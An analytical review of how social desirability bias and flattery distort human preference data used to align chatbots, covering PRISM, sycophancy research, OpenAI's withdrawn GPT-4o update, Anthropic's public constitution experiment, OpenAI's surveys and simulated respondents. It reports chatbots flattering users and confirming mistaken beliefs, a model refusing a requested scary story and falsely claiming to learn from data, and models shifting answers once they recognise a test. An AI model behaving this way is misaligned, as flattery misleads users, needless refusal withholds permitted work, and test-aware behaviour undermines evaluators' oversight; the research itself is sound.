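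Agreement between raters is no better a safeguard. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts how researchers classified television programmes by how violent they were and worked hard to make their coders agree. The coders agreed, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would have grouped them together. Detailed instructions can make ratings uniform by replacing the raters' judgement with the instructions' definition.

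To measure desirability pressure directly, researchers would have to randomly vary who can see the ratings or what raters think the ratings are for. Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms did this. The bargaining games by Treiman and her colleagues did vary what players thought their choices were for, but the players were dividing money, not rating responses. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) examines the bias in language models that label text for social scientists. It describes how one model may underuse the label "harmful" while another overuses it to avoid seeming permissive. If human raters differ in the same way, a developer can't assume that the bias always favours caution.

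In the PRISM study, Kirk and colleagues found that participants gave significantly lower scores to refusals and to phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", although these and other features of style explained only 6% of the variation in scores. This suggests that paid raters don't always reward the response that looks responsible. But these participants had chosen the topic and wanted an answer. The finding may not apply to people who rate refusals in strangers' conversations, since they don't need the answer themselves.

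### What people do instead of what they say

Developers could survey people less and instead track which responses they like and whether they come back. A user who presses a thumbs-up button at home has little reason to try to impress anyone. PRISM also suggests that people's stated views are a poor guide to what they reward. The importance participants gave to qualities such as creativity in the opening survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a response.

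The weak link isn't strong evidence that the survey answers were insincere. Kirk and colleagues think the particular conversations, the models or the task design may have weakened it. Most people also said it was important for a chatbot to be factual, fluent and helpful, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100, and when nearly everyone gives a similar answer, there is little variation to correlate with anything else.

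Ratings also have their own bias, because they record what pleased someone at that moment. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. They analysed comparisons of responses that Anthropic had collected for training, and found that whether a response matched the user's own views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. In further tests, people sometimes preferred a persuasive response that confirmed a mistaken belief to one that corrected it.

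Later experiments suggest that sycophancy can harm the people who enjoy it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom talked to a chatbot about a real conflict in their lives. Participants who got sycophantic responses became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who looked only at ratings and repeat use would have concluded that the sycophantic model was better.

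On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the measurements looked good. OpenAI had made several changes at once and thought that they may have acted together, so the episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks alone.

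Making ratings private doesn't solve this problem, because flattery appeals to people's self-image. Someone who overstates her kindness in a survey because she wants to think well of herself may, for the same reason, give a high rating to a chatbot that tells her she was right to shout at her sister.

Clicks are also weak evidence of what users think a chatbot should do for other people. Kirk and colleagues point out that a user may prefer a model that argues for her side in politics, while others want it to stay neutral. Her clicks would show that she enjoyed the argument, but not whether she thinks a chatbot that millions use should take sides.

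If a user asked for advice about her own life, such as how to deal with her sister, the developer could ask her again a month later whether the response had helped. By then the pleasure of being flattered would have worn off, and she would know how things had turned out. But this would still be a survey question, and she might not want to admit that she had taken bad advice because it flattered her.

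## Public input into written rules: Anthropic's 2023 experiment and OpenAI's 2025 survey

A developer can ask people which rules a chatbot should follow instead of asking them to rate its responses. In 2023 Anthropic and an outside group, the Collective Intelligence Project, had about 1,000 Americans propose rules and vote on them, then trained a chatbot on the results. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), who describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*, believe this chatbot was the first language model trained on rules that came from the public.

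The experiment used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a chatbot on a written list of principles. A second model compares two possible responses to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices guide the chatbot's training, much as raters' choices do in RLHF. Anthropic's employees had written the principles for Claude, so the company wanted to see what would change if other people supplied them.

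### From votes to principles

The researchers recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population on age, gender, income and region. To qualify, people had to say they had recently read news about generative AI and had discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this filter, people submitted a lot of nonsense. The filter probably made the sample unusually interested in AI. Huang and colleagues assumed it wouldn't bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but hearing of ChatGPT takes much less interest than reading about AI and discussing it.

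Participants voted on one another's statements through Polis, an online platform. They could choose "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure", and had to cast 30 votes before proposing a rule. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 per participant. (Huang and colleagues give an average of 34, which seems to be the number of votes per statement.) The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicate, offensive and nonsensical statements, along with any that were impossible to train into a model, which left 275.

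Software then sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted, and the researchers gave each statement a score:

consensus = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

This stops the larger group from outvoting the smaller one. Before the researchers cleaned the data, group A had 708 members and group B had 386. If 95% of group A and 30% of group B agreed with a statement, about 72% of all participants would support it, but its score would be only 0.285. The statements included in the constitution scored at least 0.723, which requires about 85% agreement in each group if both groups agree at the same rate.

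*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is a little unfair because a bare majority was never enough. But the score protects only the groups that the software finds. If a tenth of each group objected to a statement and everyone else agreed, the statement would score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and pass easily.

The researchers took the public's highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This produced 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's constitution. They gave no extra weight to the most popular statements, so one that had only just made the cut-off counted as much as one that nearly everybody supported.

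### Statements that merely sound good

Few people would disagree that a chatbot should be respectful, and one of the final principles asks for the response with "the most good qualities". The high cut-off favours broad statements like these, because somebody usually has a reason to object to a rule specific enough to settle a hard case. Participants saw one statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, but neither won enough support across the two groups.

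Huang and colleagues found little polarisation in the votes and suggest that public participation could transcend partisan divides. The votes can't establish this because, as the researchers acknowledge, people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. For example, a socialist and a libertarian can both vote for a fair chatbot but want opposite answers to a question about taxes.

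Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with any statement, probably mattered less. If 15% of participants agreed with everything, a statement would need support from 82% of the others, rather than 85%, to reach 85% agreement overall.

A bigger problem is that participants never had to choose between rules, so they could agree with every appealing one. The public's constitution includes a rule that the chatbot should go along with questions "without filter", but also rules favoring the response that is "least scary" and the one that is "least toxic". Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve such conflicts.

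The researchers also started the process with 21 statements of their own, to show participants what a suitable rule looked like. They thought these were unlikely to have made much difference among 275 statements. Yet at least nine of the 21 appeared in the public's constitution, several almost word for word, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution.

This matters for the finding that about half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. Anthropic's announcement of the results, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), gives a principle on human rights and equality as an example of the overlap. But that principle was one of the researchers' starting statements, adapted from Anthropic's constitution, so participants didn't come up with it independently. Their approval of it is still informative, because they rejected other starting statements.

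Social desirability bias could have affected the votes too. The instructions told participants that the rules would go directly to a chatbot and that the researchers wanted it to reflect "the public's values". Like the players who rejected unfair offers to train an AI, participants may have voted for the chatbot they thought they ought to want. The researchers identified them only by a random number, so any pressure probably came more from self-image than from fear of being judged. Huang and colleagues report no test for this bias. They also didn't analyse which statements people passed on, which might have shown where many had no opinion. They published the data so that others could do this.

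### What the public's chatbot did differently

Anthropic trained two versions of a small model that differed only in their constitutions. The two versions did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Raters found them about equally helpful, but found the version with Anthropic's principles slightly more harmless. It scored 22 Elo points higher, which means raters would judge it more harmless in about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this difference barely statistically significant, while Anthropic had reported no significant difference.

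The model trained on the public's principles showed less stereotyping in all nine categories of a standard test. Disability was among the categories where it improved most, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility.

Its answers to opinion polls, however, were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public had asked for impartiality, so the model more often declined to give an opinion. People with strong political views may still want a chatbot to stay out of politics. A developer who judged the model by how closely it matched people's opinions would have scored it lower for the impartiality they had requested.

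Some of the differences are less likely to reflect what the public wanted. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model with Anthropic's principles wrote one, but the public's model, which had a principle favouring the "least scary" response, refused. The people who voted for that principle may have been thinking of sinister robots rather than scary stories. Another of the public's principles favoured responses that showed learning from mistakes. Asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model replied "Absolutely!" and claimed to become smarter with more data, while the other model correctly said that it didn't learn from its conversations.

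The public's principles also led to some better answers. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it wasn't, while the other model answered that it had no view. The researchers wrote these prompts to bring out differences, so the answers don't show how often the two models would differ in ordinary use. They also didn't measure how faithfully either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

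Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour next time. A participant who had seen the model refuse to write a ghost story might have voted differently on "least scary".

### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI took this more concrete approach two years later. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Respondents had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their own language.

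Participants saw five to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree about the best response. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, three of which OpenAI generated to represent different views of a good answer. They also explained their choices and scored criteria for judging the responses. They didn't read the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models.

OpenAI compared these rankings with its rules by having a model read the Model Spec and rank the same responses. Participants agreed with this model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

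The 80% figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI doesn't define it exactly, but if it is the share of response pairs that a participant and the model ranked in the same order, guessing would score 50%. OpenAI also points out that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Some of its agreement with participants may therefore come from that training rather than from the rules. OpenAI could check this by having the same model rank the responses without the Model Spec. If agreement fell only slightly, say from 80% to 77%, the survey would be weak evidence about whether people supported the written rules.

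OpenAI reports no test for social desirability bias. Participants and the people who wrote the Model Spec may both favour responses that sound responsible, which would raise agreement between participants' rankings and the Spec even if participants privately wanted something else. Having to explain their rankings to the researchers may have made participants more likely to rank such responses highly. OpenAI could have tested this by telling a random half of participants that they wouldn't have to explain their rankings, then comparing the two groups' rankings.

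Participants may not always have chosen the most respectable response. During its internal review, OpenAI considered whether "permissive rules" could enable mass manipulation. It also noted that participants had judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional dependence on a chatbot. This suggests that participants wanted looser rules in some areas, although a more private survey might have shown an even stronger preference.

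### Turning rankings into rules

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, a researcher read the answers and suggested changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. In the other, a model found patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher noticed subtler points, such as a wish for the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method could handle far more answers.

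One advantage of written rules is that the people drafting them can discount a biased survey. The automated method removes this advantage. If participants preferred a response because it looked virtuous, the model would generate a rule that favoured such responses, and the rule would score well because it reproduced the bias.

People at OpenAI still reviewed every proposal. The company adopted some changes, postponed others, and set some aside on principle or because they were impractical. Besides what participants wanted, the reviewers considered safety policy and whether a model could reliably infer a user's intent. OpenAI was also less willing to change the rules that rank highest in the Model Spec, which may be sensible but means that public input had the least influence on them.

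OpenAI acknowledges it never showed participants its final proposals, so it can't be sure it understood what participants meant. It also says they judged each response in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. It recommends that future surveys give participants more context and more time to deliberate. Someone who ranked an explicit story first might rank it lower after thinking about how a chatbot could check a user's age. The company forums described earlier allow that kind of discussion, but they can cover only a few dozen questions, while OpenAI's participants ranked responses to about a thousand prompts.

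### Can people say why they chose?

A ranking records which response someone preferred but not why. In January 2026 OpenAI published a dataset of the criteria that participants in the same survey had scored. After ranking the four responses, each participant rated six criteria that a response might meet, on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). After cleaning, the dataset contains 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

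In one prompt, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women for leadership roles without being sued. Participants on average favoured a response that stated "a clear moral objection", but also one with a neutral, non-judgemental tone that didn't scold the manager. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four compatible criteria for each prompt, and for this one it includes neither. Dropping both keeps the list consistent but leaves developers without guidance on whether the chatbot should tell the manager that he is wrong.

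To score a response, Hitzig and colleagues add up the criteria it meets, and divide by the highest total possible. Each criterion contributes

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

A criterion that 16 people rated 8 on average would contribute 8 × 2 = 16. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10 would contribute 10, because nobody else could see or rate it. One person's idea can therefore count for more than half as much as a criterion that 16 people rated highly. In the shorter version, every criterion counts equally.

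The researchers tested the scores in a second study with 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the first. Each person saw some of a set of 140 prompts and ranked three responses to each: the one the crowd had liked best in the first study and two rewritten versions of it. People preferred the response with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings, the scores matched the crowd's order for about 75% of pairs.

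Some of the errors were unavoidable because people disagree. If 70% of people prefer one response and 30% prefer the other, no single score can predict more than 70% of their choices. The three responses were also hard to tell apart because they were versions of the same response. Even so, in about a quarter of pairs, the crowd as a whole preferred the response that scored lower on the criteria.

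The criteria may not have been participants' real reasons for choosing a response. Participants rated the criteria after choosing, when they may have been looking for a way to justify their choice. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the ready-made criteria may have influenced people's answers. For example, a participant who liked a response because it was funny might see "maintain a respectful tone" on the list and give it a 9.

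The second study shows that the criteria partly predict what people will prefer, but a made-up justification could do that too. Suppose a participant likes long answers but says she chose one for its thorough evidence. Long answers usually contain more evidence, so the criterion would predict her next choice even though she really cared about length. The scores also worked about as well for people who hadn't taken part in the first study. That is useful to a developer who wants to predict the public's preferences, but it is little evidence of whether the participants had correctly described their own.

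A better test would be whether a participant's own ratings predict her later choices better than other people's ratings do. The researchers could try this with the 685 people who came back. They could also ask a random half of participants for their criteria before showing them any responses. If those criteria predicted choices much worse than criteria given afterward, it would suggest that people come up with many of the usual reasons after choosing, to justify their choices.

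The CoVal scores already give some reason for doubt. They matched the crowd's ranking of the original responses in only 61% of pairs, although the same people had rated the criteria just after ranking those responses. The model applying OpenAI's rules had agreed with participants about 80% of the time. OpenAI may have calculated the two figures differently, and a short list of criteria can't capture everything people like about a response. But if the figures are roughly comparable, a model using the company's rules predicted people's rankings better than their own stated reasons did.

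The dataset could also help detect social desirability bias. If people rate moral objections highly but consistently rank responses that contain them below responses that don't, they may be overstating how much they want a chatbot to moralise. The responses would have to be alike in other ways, since one with a moral objection might also be longer or less useful.

### Asking people to write the rules

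Both companies gave participants statements or criteria to react to. PRISM also asked its 1,500 participants to imagine instructing an AI and describe, in two to five sentences, how it should always behave. This question was open-ended, so participants had no statements to agree with and no forced choice to make.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted these answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, appearing in 49% of answers, and no other value appeared in as many as a quarter. The same participants had rated the importance of a chatbot being factual at well over 80 out of 100 on average. Someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted or not thought about it until the researchers asked. The answers averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe them as top-of-mind preferences rather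 than considered ones.

People who asked for truthfulness also meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus, while others wanted every side of an argument so they could decide for themselves. A few wanted unpopular claims they thought chatbots were suppressing. All of them could have voted for the principle in Anthropic's experiment that a response should be "as truthful as possible". One PRISM participant asked a chatbot whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed its accurate replies as propaganda.

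Free-text answers also revealed disagreements that a vote on pleasant-sounding statements would hide. Of the 15% of participants who said whether a chatbot should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. Of the 11% who mentioned restrictions on what it could say, 65% wanted them and 23% objected. One objector had wanted to practise coming out to a transphobic parent, but the chatbot refused to play the parent. A developer who only counted votes for "least harmful" wouldn't have learned that such a restriction could stop someone from getting help.

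The question still influenced the answers. It suggested that people might want different behaviour for professional help and for storytelling, and many participants then made that distinction. The exact percentages also depend partly on who sorted the answers. Two people who independently sorted a sample reached an agreement score of 0.49, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

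Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked 50 PRISM conversations. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases the participant chose the response with the most mistakes. These participants may not have noticed the errors, so their choices don't show that people's requests for truthfulness are insincere. But Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale go too far when they treat chatbots' continuing tendency to make things up as a sign that developers have failed to identify what people want. A developer can know that users want accurate answers and still not know how to build a chatbot that always gives them.

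### Interviewing people about their choices

A follow-up question could clarify what someone means by "truthful". Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used a chatbot to ask such questions in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They criticise Anthropic's experiment for collecting comments too vague to count as values, although participants had rejected one of the paper's examples, "The AI should not give advice".

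Moral graph elicitation defines a value as something a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for its own sake. If you are choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, you might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a real conversation. Only checking for quiet reflects a value, because it shows what friendship means to you.

The researchers tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive prompts, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It works roughly as follows:

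1. A chatbot interviews a participant about how the AI should respond and what she has paid attention to in similar choices of her own.
2. It summarises her answers on a "values card" with a title, a short description and a list of the things she attends to.
3. Participants compare pairs of cards and say which value is wiser for that situation.
4. The researchers combine these judgements into a network, the moral graph, in which the values that people judge wisest rise to the top.

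The cards are much more specific than the principles in Anthropic's experiment. For one person, honesty might mean admitting the limits of her evidence, and for another it might mean speaking from the heart when it is difficult. A model could act on either description more easily than on an instruction to be honest.

The method can also find common ground behind political slogans. A participant who starts from "pro-choice" might end up with a card about helping the girl decide without imposing an agenda, while one who stresses tradition might end up with a card about helping her find people with more life experience. A chatbot could follow both cards. But the cards may leave out what the two people disagree about. Someone who believes that abortion is murder has a view about what the girl should do, and a card about seeking advice from more experienced people doesn't express it.

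Klingefjord and colleagues argue that such values are somewhat harder to fabricate, because people learn what to pay attention to only by acting on a value regularly. This is plausible for people who claim a value they have never acted on, but less convincing for those who exaggerate. A man who is only occasionally patient with his children could still describe in detail what patience involves. Asking which value is *wiser* may also invite people to pick the one that sounds more admirable. In the trial, values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest. Other participants may have recognised the women's experience or felt they ought to defer to it.

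Of the participants, 89% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair. These results are a good sign for public acceptance, but weak evidence that the cards were accurate. The chatbot turns a few hesitant answers into an eloquent description of what someone cares about, and most people would be happy to recognise themselves in it. To test this, researchers could sometimes show a participant a card from a stranger's interview and say that it summarises their own. If most people accepted the stranger's card, their approval of their own card would be little evidence of its accuracy.

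## Language models in place of respondents

Instead of surveying people, a developer could have a language model answer as members of the public might. Surveys are slow and expensive, and Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that organisations worldwide spend $35.1 billion a year on survey research. A model can answer thousands of questions overnight, including ones too narrow to be worth putting to a thousand people.

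*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), describes three uses for simulated respondents. Researchers can test a questionnaire on them before real people see it, use them to fill in answers that real people left blank, or replace people altogether. Some companies already sell "samples" that contain no humans. Rothschild and colleagues consider replacing people particularly risky, because the results can look like plausible survey data without reflecting what people think.

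### Simulating an election survey

In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) tested how closely simulated answers match real ones. They took 5,441 participants in the 2020 American National Election Studies, an academic survey about politics, and calculated the distribution of eight traits among them: race, age, gender, ideology, party, church attendance, interest in politics and habit of discussing politics. They then created 5,441 imaginary respondents by drawing each trait at random in the same proportions.

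The researchers gave the model each profile in a few plain sentences. One described a 43-year-old Black man, slightly liberal and politically independent, who doesn't attend church. The profile was followed by a single survey question, which the model had to answer with the number of one of the options. Repeating this for every profile produced a set of percentages to compare with the real survey. Because the researchers drew each trait separately, some profiles combined traits that rarely occur together, so they compared only the totals and didn't claim to predict any real person's answer.

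The profiles did affect the answers. On a measure of mismatch that runs from 0 to 1, GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 0.090 with full profiles and 0.265 with none. Leaving ideology and party out of the profiles raised the score to 0.186. These were also the only two traits for which the simulation reproduced much of the difference between real groups. A simulated teacher's opinion of religious jokes might therefore depend far more on her party than on her religion.

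### The desirability gap

Chapala and colleagues labelled the answers to nine questions according to which one seemed socially desirable. For example, one question asked whether the government should spend more, less or the same on helping people pay for health insurance, and they labelled "increase" as the desirable answer. For a question like this,

desirability gap = share of simulated respondents who choose the desirable answer − share of real respondents who choose it

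For questions with an ordered scale, the gap is the difference between the simulated and real respondents' average answers, divided by the length of the scale. A positive gap means that the simulated respondents gave more socially desirable answers on average than real ones. GPT-4.1-mini had a gap of 0.198 on health insurance, so its simulated respondents chose "increase" about 20 percentage points more often than real ones.

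The table shows the averages across the nine questions for GPT-4.1-mini and two of Meta's open models.

| Model | Average gap | Average size of gap, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.224 | 0.314 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.117 | 0.178 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.187 | 0.198 |

The larger Llama model's low average is misleading because some of its errors cancelled out. The model chose the socially desirable answer much too often on racial diversity and drug addiction, but supported gay marriage less often than real respondents did.

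The gap may also reflect political leaning, because left-leaning respondents were more likely to give the desirable answer on all nine questions. A model that leaned left would therefore have a positive gap too. The left-right divide was weak only on the questions about drug addiction and gender roles, where GPT-4.1-mini had gaps of 0.301 and −0.048. This is some evidence of a pull towards desirable answers, but two questions are too few to show how much of the 0.187 gap comes from it. The choice of desirable answers is also open to doubt, since Stocké's German respondents disagreed about which opinions were respectable.

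### Changing the prompt

Chapala and colleagues tried several ways of reducing the gap, most of them borrowed from surveys of people. The table shows how each method changed the average size of the gap. Negative numbers mean that the simulated answers moved closer to the real ones.

| Change to the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask what "this respondent" would think | −0.064* | +0.029 | −0.043* |
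| Do the same and reword some questions more neutrally | −0.065* | +0.043 | −0.050 |
| Reverse the meaning of the question (six questions) | +0.012 | +0.157 | +0.114 |
| Tell the model to value logic and evidence | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042* |
| Ask for sincerity and promise not to judge | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065* |

(An asterisk means that the 95% confidence interval across questions excludes zero.)

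Asking about "this respondent" instead of "you" cut the gap by about a fifth for two of the three models. This resembles asking students about their peers' use of AI instead of their own. Chapala and colleagues suggest that the wording may make the prompt look less like an evaluation, reduce the model's tendency to agree with the user, or lead it to predict an answer rather than play a role. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

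Asking GPT-4.1-mini for sincerity and promising not to judge widened its gap by about a third. The researchers suggest that the request for sincerity may have made the prompt look more like an evaluation, but they didn't test this. A promise not to judge can help with people because it gives them less to lose by answering honestly, but there was little reason to expect the same effect on a model, which has no job or reputation to protect.

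Chapala and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to simulate Dutch, German and British respondents to the World Values Survey. The third-person version was the better wording, but there were only two of eight questions on which it both reduced an excess of desirable answers and brought the answers closer to the real ones in all three countries.

### A second layer of bias

The desirability gap compares a model with what people told an election survey, and those people may have been shading their answers too. The teacher from the first section has a private view of 40 on religious jokes, thinks the respectable answer is 80, and tells a survey 50. A model that predicted 50 would have a gap of zero. Suppose instead that the model's answer moves a further quarter of the way towards the respectable one:

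50 + 0.25 × (80 − 50) = 57.5

The gap is then 7.5 points on the 100-point scale, or 0.075, but the simulated answer is 17.5 points from her private view. A prompt that removed the gap would only bring the answer back to 50. If a model produced her private view of 40, its gap would be −0.10, which the researchers would count as an error.

The benchmark also leaves out people who don't answer surveys. Chapala and colleagues didn't weight the election survey to match the US population, so a perfect score would mean matching the people who took part. In Norway, survey participants were considerably more likely to vote than people who were sampled but didn't take part.

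### Personality tests for models

Models also tend to give socially approved answers when nobody asks them to play a particular person. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave several models a 100-item questionnaire on five personality traits. They varied how many questions they gave a model at once and started a new session for each batch. GPT-4's average neuroticism score, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 2.87 when it answered one question at a time to 2.02 when it answered 20 at a time. Its scores for extraversion, openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness rose by 0.7 to 1.0 points.

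GPT-4's scores shifted by an average of 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 88th percentile. All eight models shifted in the socially desirable direction. When the researchers compared one question with ten, the shift ranged from 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2 to 1.06 for GPT-4.

Salecha and colleagues think the extra questions let the model recognize that it is taking a personality test. Given five random questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of such a test more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 about the test had roughly the same effect as showing it five questions, even when it answered only one, which suggests that the shift didn't come from keeping its answers consistent with one another. Reversing every statement halved the shift, so a habit of agreeing with statements can't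 fully explain it.

It is harder to say which answers were biased. A person who exaggerates her kindness privately holds a different view of herself, but GPT-4's answers to single questions may not reflect a more honest view. Most of those scores were close to 3, the middle of the scale, so they could be noncommittal.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested nine newer models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented people with known personalities, answering once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. When the models rated statements one at a time, the instruction to impress shifted all nine in the socially desirable direction on all five traits. When they instead compared pairs of equally flattering statements, only four of the 45 shifts were still statistically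 significant.

The paired questions matched the invented personalities somewhat less well, perhaps partly because they produced half as many answers. Okada and colleagues told the models to impress, so their results show that newer models can shift their answers on request, but not that they still do so unprompted.

Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, gave no such instruction. They compared the answers of people and 11 open models on surveys that describe an imaginary person and ask for a judgement. In one, Germans rated how close a relationship they could imagine having with the person, from "should not come to Germany" to "family member". Religion, nationality, employment and other traits varied at random across the descriptions, which makes it less obvious to people that the survey is about prejudice.

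German respondents gave lower ratings to Muslims and to people from mainly Muslim countries. Some models did the opposite, rating Syrians above Poles or Ukrainians. Such effects were particularly strong in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that this later training contributes to the bias. That would be expected if the training rewards answers that raters approve of. Weeber and colleagues suspect that naming a marginalised group is enough to prompt the socially desirable answer. If so, a description that hides a survey's purpose from people wouldn't prevent the bias in models.

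### People who let a model answer

Simulated answers can also enter a survey without the researchers' knowledge. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, surveyed participants from a popular online research platform, and 34% said they had used a language model to help them answer open-ended questions. Others may have used one and denied it, as students may do when asked about their own AI use. The share of answers written with a model's help may still be lower than 34%, since someone who has used a model once may write most of her answers herself.

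Janet Xu first heard about the problem from a colleague who had noticed odd survey answers. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the answers were longer and more pleasant than usual, with fewer typos and less of the snark Xu expects from people.

Zhang and colleagues studied how such help might affect the data by comparing text from language models with answers that people wrote for three studies before ChatGPT existed. The models' answers were more alike and more positive, particularly when they described social groups in response to sensitive questions. The difference could be smaller in real surveys, because participants who edit a model's draft may put some of their own views back.

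This could badly distort what a developer learns from open-ended questions, such as PRISM's question about how an AI should behave. Suppose that a quarter of people who write their own answers mention respect, but a model's answers always do. If models wrote 34% of the answers, the share mentioning respect would be

0.34 × 1 + 0.66 × 0.25 = 0.505, or about 51%

The developer would think that respect mattered to twice as many people as would have mentioned it themselves. More privacy wouldn't help, because these respondents may not be trying to impress anyone. Someone with a rude opinion of chatbots might accept a polite paragraph just to finish quickly, and someone with no opinion could submit a thoughtful one.

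Rothschild and colleagues distinguish respondents who use a language model to tidy their wording, respondents who have it write the answer, and bots that deceptively complete whole surveys. They think that instructions and disclosure can deal with the first two, but that researchers need ways to detect the bots.

### What the polling profession asks for

The AAPOR report proposes that researchers disclose whether AI asked the questions, answered them or analysed the results. It also proposes that they describe what the AI did, whether and how humans checked its work, and how many humans responded. Rothschild and colleagues don't want researchers to report the number of simulated respondents, because it is a poor measure of data quality. A model can produce 5,000 answers as easily as 500, and all of them can share the same bias.

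The report also says that researchers shouldn't call simulated respondents "participants", or use words such as "poll" and "survey" for AI-generated data. AAPOR's members still had to vote on the required disclosures when the report came out in May 2026. For studies that others may want to reproduce, the report encourages researchers to publish details such as the model's version, settings and prompts. Small changes to any of these can change the answers.

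Rothschild and colleagues recommend including at least some real people whenever a model stands in for respondents, because disclosing that answers are simulated doesn't make them accurate. Researchers can then check whether the simulation reproduces the overall percentages and the relationships between answers, such as whether people who trust AI companies also want fewer restrictions on chatbots. This check matters most on new topics, where older surveys may be outdated or nonexistent.

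## Which answer should count: the private, the public or the considered one

An answer can be biased only relative to a correct answer. The schoolteacher's answer of 50 on religious jokes was 10 points above her private view and 30 above the view she would have reached after discussion. If 50 is the figure she would defend to her colleagues, perhaps it wasn't biased. Survey methods can help a developer measure any of these views more accurately, but they can't determine which one it should use.

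### What people want in private

The case for counting private answers is much like the case for the secret ballot. People depend on employers, relatives and neighbours, who influence the result if a survey records only what people dare to say. Private answers are also a better guide to what people will be content to live with. For example, someone who praises a strict rule to look responsible may be annoyed when a chatbot applies it to her.

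But private views include prejudice. Suppose a list experiment correctly found that many people would be angry if a Black family moved in next door. That would be worth knowing, but it wouldn't justify building a chatbot that helps them keep the family out. The economist John Harsanyi similarly argued that we take other people's preferences into account out of sympathy, and that sympathy can't require anyone to help sadists cause needless suffering, however many sadists there are.

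The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished what people want for themselves from what they want other people to have, and called the latter external preferences. The teacher is the best judge of whether she enjoys a joke about bishops, but that gives her no special authority over whether a comedian she has never met should be able to get help writing one. Most rules for a chatbot with millions of users are about what other people may have, so the argument that people know their own lives best gives little support for basing those rules on private views.

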